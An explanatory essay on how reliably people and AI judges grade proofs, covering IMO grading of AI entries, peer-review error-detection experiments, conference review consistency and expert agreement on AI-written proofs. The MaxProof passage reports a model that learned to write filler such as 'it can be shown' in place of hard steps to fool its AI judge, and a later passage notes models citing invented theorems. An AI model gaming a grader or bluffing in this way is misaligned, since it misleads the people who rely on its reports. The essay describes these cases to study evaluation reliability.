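Olympiad marks tend to be near the top or bottom of the scale. Of the British team's 36 marks in 2026, 22 were 6 or 7, 13 were 0 or 1, and one was a 3. This is partly deliberate. The British Mathematical Olympiad explains in its markers' report on a 2025 national paper that many olympiad schemes make it impossible to score 5 out of 10. The schemes follow the logical structure of the problem and reward correct arguments more than correct calculations. GCSE and A-level examiners, by contrast, often give credit for individual techniques even when these don't help solve the problem.

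In the Putnam competition, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, graders score each problem out of 10, but nearly all marks are either 0 to 2 or 8 to 10. An essentially complete solution loses a point or two for minor flaws, and an attempt that makes little progress may gain a point or two for a useful idea.

A gap of this kind removes many small disagreements, since two graders who both consider a solution incomplete have only three marks to choose from. But it makes the remaining disagreements larger. If one grader thinks a missing step is a minor flaw and the other thinks it is the main difficulty of the problem, their marks will differ by at least six points.

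Suppose two graders mark 100 solutions on a full ten-point scale and differ by one point on 20 of them. On a scale with a gap, they differ by six points on 3 solutions and agree on the other 97. The average difference barely changes, from 0.20 to 0.18 points, while the agreement rate rises from 80% to 97%. But quadratic weighted kappa squares each difference, so the total penalty rises from 20 to 108. The agreement rate alone would make the second set of grades look far more reliable, even though the graders disagree completely about three solutions. At the 2026 IMO, the gold boundary was six points above the silver boundary.

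### Two ways of grading AI solutions in 2025

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. The Express Tribune reported that the IMO was coordinating officially with some AI developers for the first time.

Under this arrangement, IMO coordinators graded and certified DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria as students' work, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The announcement quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score and calling the solutions clear and precise. OpenAI used three former IMO medallists instead. They graded the answers independently and all agreed on the scores, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math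 Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. The IMO had earlier invited OpenAI to enter a version of the contest that did not use ordinary language, but the company declined because it was concentrating on models that write ordinary prose.

DeepMind's graders were more independent than OpenAI's because they worked for the contest rather than the company. OpenAI had three people grade separately, which protects against one person's mistake, but a company that picks its own graders can't easily rule out a bias they share.

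DeepMind's graders also had the official marking schemes. In a June 2025 discussion of AI attempts at olympiad problems, before the contest, Joseph Myers pointed out that the IMO's schemes are not public, so a proper comparison with students would require coordinators to mark the AI scripts (Myers and Buzzard, 2025, *Zulip Chat Archive*). OpenAI's medallists presumably worked without the schemes. A flawless solution earns 7 under any scheme, but the scheme can affect the mark when a proof has a small gap. A single point mattered here because 35 was exactly the gold boundary (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). The 2025 scheme for problem 3 was so harsh that vEnhance called over the problem captain several times to assure a leader that it really was that strict. A medallist without the scheme might well have given 7 to a solution that coordinators would have marked down to 6.

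DeepMind's announcement does not mention any attempt to hide from the graders that a machine had written the solutions. Hiding it would have been difficult, because a typed proof in polished English is easy to tell from a student's handwritten script. OpenAI's solutions were also distinctive, written in an odd, clipped style. Mathematicians judge the same argument differently depending on who they think wrote it, but the effect for a machine is unclear. A grader might check its proof more suspiciously, or give it the benefit of the doubt because it reads like a professional's.

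Neither set of graders could verify how the models had produced the solutions. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar said that the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing power was used, whether humans were involved and whether the results were reproducible. The article also explains that models often generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. This selection affects the fairness of the contest, and it also affects the grading, because a flawed proof that has passed a model's own checks is likely to contain an error that is hard to see.

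### The dispute over official grading

Some IMO graders objected to the claims of official grading. In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of them calls such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few coordinators is very different from grading through channels that the leaders of problem setting and coordination have endorsed. Employees of one AI company had approached graders with laptops at a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked them to mark solutions on the spot.

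*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes similar scenes and explains that such marking leaves out parts of real coordination, in which graders use the confidential scheme, hear from leaders, and consult other coordinators and problem captains to keep marks consistent. The coordinator also complains that no formal rules governed AI participation. A student's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero, but a company could presumably have kept a poor result to itself.

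The companies also disagreed about when they were allowed to announce. Willison's blog post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* quotes both. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the IMO Board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked the company only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. This matters for grading because a company in a hurry to publish has a reason to seek a quick verdict.

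The graders' objections weaken the claim that AI solutions went through the same process as students' scripts, but they give little reason to doubt the scores. Dolinar publicly confirmed DeepMind's score, and both companies published their solutions. One commenter on the coordinator's post had looked at both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought they would most likely all earn 7s. Commenters said less about problem 3, which had the harsh scheme.

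### Who graded the 2026 scores

A year later, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores at the IMO in Shanghai. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), scored all 42 points. Huawei announced the same score for its Celia system, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned perfect scores.

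Companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers did the grading. These conditions would answer some of the complaints from 2025. But the public confirmation is weaker than DeepMind had, because the statement that the organisers did the grading comes from Xiaohongshu. In late November 2026, the latest items on the IMO's *News* (2026) page were about the closing ceremony and former contestants who had won Fields Medals, and none announced AI results.

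Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also reported perfect scores of 42 for four models that he tested on the 2026 problems outside the contest. GMA News does not name anyone who graded the solutions.

Developers also report their models' scores on past olympiads. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO for a model from the AI company MiniMax, eleven months after that year's coordinators had finished. During training, an AI verifier compared the model's proofs with a rubric and scored them from 0 to 7, the scale coordinators use. In an earlier training run with a single AI judge, the model's proofs had grown to about three times their original length, and the model had learned to write phrases such as "it can be shown" in place of the hard part of the argument. The judge rarely detected this. MiniMax therefore switched to three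 AI judges and used the lowest of their scores, which meant rejecting more correct proofs but accepting fewer flawed ones. A 7 from an AI judge may thus mean something quite different from a 7 agreed on by two coordinators and a team leader.

### Judges who already know the answer

Countries must submit a solution with every problem they propose for the IMO. By the time coordinators read a script, they have tried the problem themselves, discussed other approaches and agreed on what each step is worth. vEnhance took about an hour to write a full solution to problem 3 in 2025, then read around a hundred students' attempts at it. For the snail problem, the coordinators could compare each script with a nearly complete description of the strategies that work.

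Olympiad grading cannot show how well experts judge a proof they could not have found themselves, because even a coordinator who fails to solve an IMO problem can read the official solution before marking. A referee of a new research proof usually has no independent solution to compare it with and may not know whether the theorem is true. The proof may also be far longer than anything a student can write by hand in an afternoon.

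## Peer review and the errors it misses

In peer review, journals and conferences ask researchers to judge the work of others in their field. The referee is roughly the author's equal and may know less about the particular problem. With no official solution or definitive mark to check against, the editor usually can't tell when a referee has missed a mistake. Investigators can count missed errors by planting some in a manuscript before it is reviewed.

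### Errors planted in medical papers

Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a British medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal had accepted and, with the authors' permission, added eight weaknesses to it. They sent it to 420 potential reviewers and got reports from 221, according to their summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from some reviewers nor requiring some to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found. Hiding the names may have made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection. Their odds of doing so were about half those of reviewers who saw the names, although the estimate was imprecise.

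William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a paper about an invented drug trial, put ten major errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 reviewers who responded found about a third of the major errors, and roughly two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

The largest of these experiments involved 607 BMJ reviewers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) put nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer during the study. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

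Some reviewers may have listed few errors because they found a fatal flaw, recommended rejection and stopped reading. But this can't be the main explanation for the short lists, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop and found even fewer errors. Fewer than 40% of them noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

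Editors often ask two or three people to review a paper, but the extra reviewers help less than one might expect because some errors are much easier to see than others. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30% chance of spotting any given error, together they would find 66% of the errors (1 − 0.7³). Suppose instead that a third of the errors are conspicuous and the rest are subtle, and that each reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting each conspicuous error and a 10% chance of spotting each subtle one. One reviewer still finds 30% on average, but three together find only about 51%, and nearly all the errors they miss are subtle.

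Schroter and colleagues also tested whether training helps. They randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Both trained groups found more major errors soon afterwards, but six months later the advantage was no longer apparent, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes changes to scientific publishing. Trained reviewers did not spend longer on a paper, but they were more likely to recommend rejecting it. Training may therefore have worked partly by making reviewers harsher, which is easier than teaching them to notice errors. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

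These experiments directly measure how many errors reviewers miss, which very few studies of expert judgement do. However, their miss rates do not apply to mathematics. The errors were mostly faults in the design or analysis of a medical study, and a medical reviewer does not have to follow a chain of reasoning in which one mistake invalidates the conclusion. The investigators also chose how many errors to plant and how well to hide them, and a typical accepted manuscript presumably does not contain nine major errors.

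Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. This difficulty in noticing missing material may well carry over to proofs, since a gap in a proof is also an omission and a reader can pass over it without misreading a line.

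In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used papers in astrophysics and machine learning, the strongest AI systems found between 57% and 73% of even the subtlest planted errors. These rates are well above those of the BMJ's reviewers, but they do not show that the systems are better reviewers, because the papers and errors were different. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to nearly everything.

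### Two committees for one paper

A conference can measure how much reviewers' judgments vary by having two groups review the same papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has done this twice. Many of its papers report experiments, and some contain proofs. In 2014, programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence randomly selected about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. They split the reviewers into two groups, and each group judged the selected papers independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) discusses the results in retrospect.

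*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers. They created a hidden copy of each selected paper and gave the copy its own reviewers and area chair, the person who recommends a decision. The reviewers did not know about the second committee, but the authors did and had to answer both sets of reviews.

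| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Chance alone would produce much of this agreement. In 2021, the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, while random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have conflicted on 35.1%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

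The 2021 figure also treats 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6%. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses this rate to test a statistical method for estimating disagreement from public review scores. Applied to ICLR, another machine learning conference, the method suggests that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers from 2017 to 2025. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it with four reviewers per paper, so the true figures for ICLR may be higher.

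Conferences have room for a limited number of papers and select them for novelty and interest as well as correctness, so two committees can both think a paper is correct and still disagree about whether it is exciting enough. If every paper did have a right verdict, a disagreement rate of 23% would mean that the committees were wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average.

Several findings suggest that much of the conflict was of this kind. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers in charge of the 203 disputed papers what had happened, and received answers about 99. In 48% of those answers, the senior reviewer described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement. Committees had also marked some decisions as open to change, and when the chairs counted these as compatible with the neighbouring decision, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. The committees were least consistent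 when choosing papers to highlight, where interest to a wide audience counts for more. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, with only three papers on both lists.

Some of the disagreements arose because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that was too similar. The conference had agreed to accept a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. The chairs rejected four papers for fatal flaws. For two more, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers.

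These six papers are about 3% of the 203 conflicts. That is a low estimate of how often a conflict involved an error, since it leaves out errors that could be fixed. Errors that both committees missed do not show up in the experiment.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure taste more directly, using about 6,000 review scores from 2014. They modelled the score that reviewer j gave to paper i as a sum of three parts:

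y = f + b + e

Here f is the part of the score that all of the paper's reviewers share, b is reviewer j's general leniency or severity, and e is the part specific to reviewer j's view of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. After correcting for leniency, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

The half that Cortes and Lawrence call "subjective" includes more than differences in taste. If one reviewer finds a mistake in a proof and gives a 3 while two others miss it and give a 7, most of the difference goes into e. The shared part, f, can also be inaccurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree without being right if both chose papers by the number of references.

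Averaging several reviewers also helped less than the model implies. If half of the variation in one reviewer's corrected score is shared, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75 between the averages of two groups of three. The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers of the same copy discussed it and moved towards a common view, which would make them agree more with one another than with the other committee.

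### What referees check in mathematics

Mathematics journals also select for importance, but the most prestigious ones often judge it separately from correctness. Greiffenhagen (2023) describes how their editors first ask senior experts for "quick opinions" on whether the result matters. A referee checks the proof only if these opinions are favourable. The referee usually works alone, often for six months or more, and knows who wrote the paper. There is therefore seldom a second report to show how much referees' judgments vary.

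Many referees of mathematics papers do not check every line. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2023), Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers, and collected more than 100 referee reports and related letters. Referees typically know where the hard part of a proof should be and read that closely, along with anything that looks suspicious. They seldom find a plain mistake. More often they reach a step they can't follow and ask the author to explain it. The author usually fills the gap, but occasionally withdraws the paper.

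Editors disagree about how much checking to expect from referees. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) surveyed 13 editors in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, and only about half expected a referee to check all the details of a proof. Journals give referees few instructions beyond a deadline. *Scholarly mathematical communication at a crossroads* argues that editors who insisted on full checking would scare referees away. Mathematicians generally hold the author responsible for correctness, however closely others have read the paper. *Accepted proofs* (2023) adds that many referees who ask for corrections tell the editor they do not need to see the revised version.

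The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, whom Geist and colleagues quote, puts it more harshly: "Many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed." He means that the referee reads the introduction and the theorems, glances at the proofs, and recommends publication if all seems well. This is one mathematician's impression, and practice varies widely. Two referees spent a whole summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and emailed him questions daily. Readers of a journal can't tell how carefully the referees checked a given paper.

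Even willing referees may be unable to finish checking a proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, relied on long computer calculations. It took "seven years not to be completely refereed", in the words of *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018), and the journal published it anyway.

#### Reputation and plausibility

Referees who can't check everything have to decide where to look, and they partly go by the author's name. Geist and colleagues reproduce an interview in which a mathematician described refereeing a 50-page paper by someone famous. The argument seems plausible, but the referee is not sure it is true, wonders whether the doubt only reflects their own ignorance, and has other work to do. The referee then tends to believe the paper, reasoning that the author is responsible for its correctness.

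Referees with limited time can sensibly trust an author's good record. Suppose that 5% of papers by established authors and 30% of papers by unknown authors contain a serious flaw, and that a light reading catches 30% of these flaws while a full check catches 70%. If referees read the established authors lightly and check the unknown ones fully, they miss flaws in 3.5% of papers by established authors and 9% of papers by unknown authors. The rate is lower for established authors even with the lighter reading because fewer of their papers were flawed to begin with.

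The policy works only if the author's earlier papers are a good guide to the present one. Greiffenhagen's editors said that an author has a track record only in certain areas, and that mathematicians who often publish sloppy papers get a bad reputation. A referee has no comparable record for a new AI model, or for an established author who has begun to use one.

Referees also ask whether the result is believable. Greiffenhagen cites Line Andersen, who interviewed seven mathematicians and found that referees compare a theorem with what they already know and typically check in detail only the results that look surprising. This quickly catches a theorem that contradicts a familiar example, but it does little to catch a broken proof of a true statement or of a plausible false one.

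None of these studies planted errors in mathematics papers, so they describe referees' habits but not the share of errors they miss. Geist and colleagues compared fields and found that referees seemed to agree more often in mathematical ones. They present this as a first step, and most of their mathematical examples came from conferences in theoretical computer science. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed valued refereeing because it "adds a bit of certainty", but did not believe that it guarantees correctness. They expected other mathematicians to find the mistakes in any paper important enough for people to use.

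#### An error that lasted three years

That leaves the papers that few people use. In 2023 the journal *Semigroup Forum* published a paper by Alonso Castillo-Ramirez and a co-author about G-sets, which are sets with a group of symmetries that moves their points around. The paper counts how many extra maps one needs to generate every map from such a set to itself that respects the symmetries. Its last section contains a delicate calculation, and the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed the kernels of some of these maps. A map's kernel records which points it sends to the same place.

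The mistake survived refereeing. The co-author, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, noticed it in 2026, and a few months later ChatGPT 5.6 Sol pointed out the same problem when Castillo-Ramirez asked it to check the paper. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) reports that the theorem still seems to hold once the description is corrected, so comparing the result with known facts would not have exposed the error. Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether the calculation was entirely right, but his suspicion did not lead him straight to the flaw.

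Errors can last much longer, even in work on famous problems. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a supposed proof of the four-colour conjecture, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Eleven years passed before Percy Heawood showed that the proof was wrong.

Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. Some of the stated theorems had counterexamples. He estimates that he can verify an objection in minutes if it names a lemma and the case where the lemma fails, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found nothing.

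### A search for counterexamples

In October 2026 MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, published a larger search of the same kind. It used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and look for explicit counterexamples. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich who worked on the search, summarises the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

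| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge: the intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |

In the earlier group, nearly two thirds of the papers had main theorems that were false as literally written, though most of the errors were minor. For instance, a theorem might fail only for the empty set, which the author never meant to include. Major errors appeared in 39 papers.

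A counterexample is unusually easy to verify. If a theorem makes a claim about every finite group of a certain kind, and someone offers one group as a counterexample, a reader only has to confirm that the group meets the theorem's conditions and that the conclusion is false for it. The reader does not need to understand the proof or find its mistake. Gehrunger writes that each counterexample was verified before the researchers classified it by severity, but it is unclear from the summary whether people or a model did the verifying. Even when the example is sound, someone has to judge whether the paper's definitions, perhaps stated twenty pages earlier, exclude it, and whether the repair is simple enough to call the error minor.

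The 6% is only a loose guide to how many papers contain serious errors. The search covered main theorems, so it missed false lemmas that don't make the main results false. It also could find only errors that make a theorem false, and it would have missed the mistake in Castillo-Ramirez's Theorem 17 because that theorem appears to be true. Some false theorems have no counterexample that a model can easily construct. If, for example, half of all serious errors made a main theorem false and the model found counterexamples to half of those theorems, the true rate would be 24%. But if some of the 39 counterexamples relied on a misread definition that verification didn't catch, or if the researchers classed repairable errors as major, the share of papers with major errors of this type would be below 6%.

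The 6% also doesn't measure what referees miss, because arXiv does not referee papers. A journal's referee may have caught some of these errors later. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring this in *To Err Is Human*, by building a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and running it on AI papers that had passed peer review. Any genuine mistake the checker found had survived review, though an editor may have known about a small mistake and let it stand.

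#### Why the rate fell

The fall from 6% to 1.5% is probably not just luck. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 later papers would have had major errors, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been about 1%. Minor errors also fell by nearly half. But the new rate is very uncertain because only two papers had major errors. A true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5% is compatible with that count.

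Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that authors had begun to run their drafts through an AI model and fix what it found. Many colleagues had told him privately that they now do this, and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. If so, the later papers really do have fewer errors, at least of the kind such models can find.

His other, less reassuring explanation is that a model may find it harder to spot errors in an argument that a model helped to write. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from those two months acknowledged some use of AI. The later papers could therefore contain as many errors as before, with more of them going undetected. Searching for counterexamples offers some protection, since a counterexample refutes a false theorem however persuasive its proof is. But the checking model still has to think of the right example, and it may overlook the same unusual cases as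 the model that helped with the paper.

Both explanations could be partly right, and the published rates are not enough to separate them. Comparing papers from the same two months that acknowledged using AI with those that did not would help a little, although authors who write with AI may also use it to check their work. A better test would be to have specialists read a sample of the papers in which the model found nothing.

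## Model proofs graded by several experts

Several research groups have had two or more experts grade the same AI-written proofs, on problems ranging from school olympiads to current research. The results show how often experts disagree about such proofs. They show less about errors that every expert missed, because usually nobody knew beforehand what was wrong with a proof.

### Olympiad proofs

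*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that MathArena ran in March 2025 of AI models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Four judges graded the solutions out of 7. All four had been on a national IMO team or had reached the last stage of selection for one. After a trial run on three problems from 2024, two judges independently graded the solutions to each problem. The USAMO does not publish solutions or marking schemes, so the team wrote its own, drawing on online forum solutions that the judges had verified. The judges did not know which model had written each solution, though anonymity was incomplete for five models added later.

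The published scores are averages over both judges and four attempts, so they don't show how often the judges differed. High agreement would have been weak evidence of reliable grading anyway, because seven of the eleven models earned less than 5% of the points and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. A judge could have matched a careful colleague on most of those solutions by giving them all zero without reading them.

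A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). When nearly every solution is correct, two judges can agree almost all the time and still disagree about every flawed one. MathArena had also changed its method, so that a jury of AI models graded the solutions and people then reviewed all of them. If the reviewers could see the jury's grades, their agreement with the jury is weaker evidence than if they had graded blind.

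MathArena also arranged for official juries to grade AI solutions to two undergraduate contests in late 2025. The Putnam's graders knew that an AI had written the solutions, while the jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition did not. The contests differ in too many other ways for their scores to show whether this knowledge affected the grading.

The largest collection of graded AI proofs, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), comes from an overlapping team. Thirteen judges with similar olympiad backgrounds graded 5,062 proofs by six AI models. The 1,010 problems came from competitions, about 84% of them at high-school level and the rest undergraduate. The judges marked each proof correct or incorrect, and passed 43%. They saw the official solution where one was available, and had written guidelines on how many omissions a correct proof could contain. After the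 first several hundred proofs, they usually also saw a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini, which pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict.

Judges could decline to grade a proof that they found too complex or convoluted. This was sensible, since they could not spend hours on each problem, but it probably excluded some of the proofs they would have disagreed about most.

### What 90.4% agreement implies

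A second judge graded about a tenth of the proofs, or roughly 500, and gave the same verdict as the first on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues list this figure as the human baseline next to the accuracy of AI judges, although it measures how often two people agreed rather than how often they were correct.

To estimate an error rate from it, the researchers assume that every judge has the same chance p of being wrong about any proof, and that the judges' errors are independent. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

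(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%. The equation has a second solution, p ≈ 95%, because judges who were nearly always wrong would agree just as often.

The 5% estimate is close to the lowest error rate that the data allow. Judges who disagree on 9.6% of proofs must have an average error rate of at least 4.8%, and any mistakes they share add to that. Suppose that 5% of the proofs mislead every judge, for example because they contain a well-hidden flaw, and that judges err independently on the rest. The judges could still agree 90.4% of the time, but each would be wrong about 10% of the proofs. If 15% of the proofs misled every judge, the error rate would be 20% at the same level of agreement.

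The judges probably made some of the same errors, because they had similar training, followed the same guidelines and often read the same o4-mini summary. If the summary drew attention to a harmless omission, both judges might overlook a fatal step elsewhere. To test whether the summaries swayed the judges, the team compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the team introduced the summaries, and found no significant difference. The judges therefore probably did not just adopt the model's opinion, but the comparison could not detect flaws that both they and o4-mini missed.

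The assumption that judges err equally on correct and flawed proofs is also doubtful. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because a judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them. By contrast, graders of the short student proofs discussed earlier mostly saw the same gaps and disagreed about how much they mattered.

Suppose that judges never reject a correct proof and overlook flaws independently. If each judge passes 43% of the proofs and two judges disagree on 9.6%, each must be passing about 8% of the flawed proofs. About 12% of the proofs that a single judge labelled correct would then be flawed. Anyone training a model on the collection should worry more about this 12% than the 5%, because those proofs would teach the model that their flaws are acceptable.

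### Marks out of seven

Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement between two experts on 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO. The researchers made these solutions by inserting errors into correct reference solutions, rather than using ordinary AI-written proofs. Each error was intended to lose particular points under MathArena's marking scheme. The experts independently marked all 48 from 0 to 7, with the marking scheme and the reference solution on screen.

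The experts gave the same mark to 28 of the 48 solutions (58%) and differed by one point on another 13, so they came within one point of each other on 85%. They differed by two points on four solutions and by more than two on three. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. The experts then discussed their disagreements and settled on one mark for each solution.

The experts could compare each solution line by line with the correct proof it followed, which made their task easier in one way than grading a new wrong argument. Even so, they gave different marks to 20 of the 48 solutions.

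The researchers also had two experts mark 50 solutions in which an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had inserted the errors. The experts gave identical marks to only 51% of these, but their marks never differed by more than one point, and weighted kappa was 0.78. Exact agreement was lower than on the first set, but weighted kappa was slightly higher.

### Graduate and research problems

In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) asked three people with extensive experience of grading graduate mathematics to judge AI answers to 11 proof problems in graph theory. The graders had reference proofs and did not know which model had written an answer. Each grader scored the answers 0, 0.5 or 1, then converted their own scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect. Kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83.

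For one pair of graders, kappa was 0.77 when the models received only the question, but 0.48 when they were also told to reason step by step. That instruction tended to make the answers longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from about 4,000 words per answer to 7,600, and the graders said they had trouble finding its main argument. Each set had only 55 answers, though, so a few changed verdicts could account for much of the difference in kappa.

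*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 problems written by research mathematicians, ranging from hard oral-exam questions for a graduate course to 23 open research questions. The mathematician who wrote a problem grades the AI answers to it without knowing which model wrote each one. An answer scores 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress or 3 for a complete solution. The grader also answers eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the logic was incorrect.

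For 43 questions, several mathematicians graded the same answers, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two scores were identical in 56.2% of the pairs and within one point in 89.6%. The main text of *IMProofBench* reports about 90% agreement on the score, which counts scores one point apart as agreement, even though one point can separate a complete solution from an incomplete one. In the other 10.4% of pairs, the scores differed by at least two points, so one grader may have seen a complete solution where the other saw only minor progress.

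Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was incorrect. Chance could account for much of the lower figure. If each grader found faulty logic in 30% of the answers, random verdicts would agree 58% of the time, and the observed 66.7% would give a kappa of only about 0.2. Some graders may also have noticed the same mistake but ticked different boxes, because the form lists conceptual errors and calculation errors separately.

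#### Rejecting a proof because of an unfamiliar theorem

Schmitt and colleagues looked into the discrepancies and found that the second expert had sometimes rejected correct work because they did not know a result the AI had cited. In these cases, the cited result was real and applied, but the second expert knew the subject less well than the question's author. The researchers therefore expect the question authors' own grades, which determine the benchmark scores, to be less affected by this problem.

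The second graders had good reason to be suspicious, because AI models do invent theorems. Schmitt and colleagues report that a model's only mistake is often a confident claim that a "well-known result" implies the key step. A grader who rejects every unfamiliar citation will reject some correct proofs, while one who trusts them all will accept proofs that rest on invented theorems. Graders can look up each citation and check that it applies, but this takes time.

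This kind of false rejection may become more common as models draw on more of the literature than any one mathematician knows. Having the question's author grade the proof helps, but even authors can encounter an unfamiliar method. One grader had not known the correct approach the models took, "even though it is relatively fundamental".

### Why the agreement rates cannot be ranked

Experts agreed on 90% of the olympiad proofs and 56% of the research proofs, but the studies differ in too many ways to show that experts generally agree less about research proofs. The table includes the agreement expected if each judge picked grades at random, with every available grade equally likely.

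| | Dekoninck and colleagues | Ospanov and colleagues, first set | Schmitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | School and undergraduate competitions | 2025 USAMO | Graduate and research level |
| Solutions | Written by AI | Reference solutions with inserted errors | Written by AI |
| What the judges had | Official solution where available, often an AI summary | Reference solution and marking scheme | Usually the author's sample solution |
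| Available grades | Correct or incorrect | 0 to 7 | 0 to 3 |
| Same grade | 90.4% | 58% | 56.2% |
| Same grade, random grading | 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Within one point | – | 85% | 89.6% |
| Within one point, random grading | – | 34% | 62.5% |

The 89.6% for research problems isn't directly comparable with the 85% for the USAMO, because the research problems were graded from 0 to 3 and the USAMO from 0 to 7. One point is a third of the shorter range but only a seventh of the longer one, so random graders would be within a point of each other far more often on the shorter scale.

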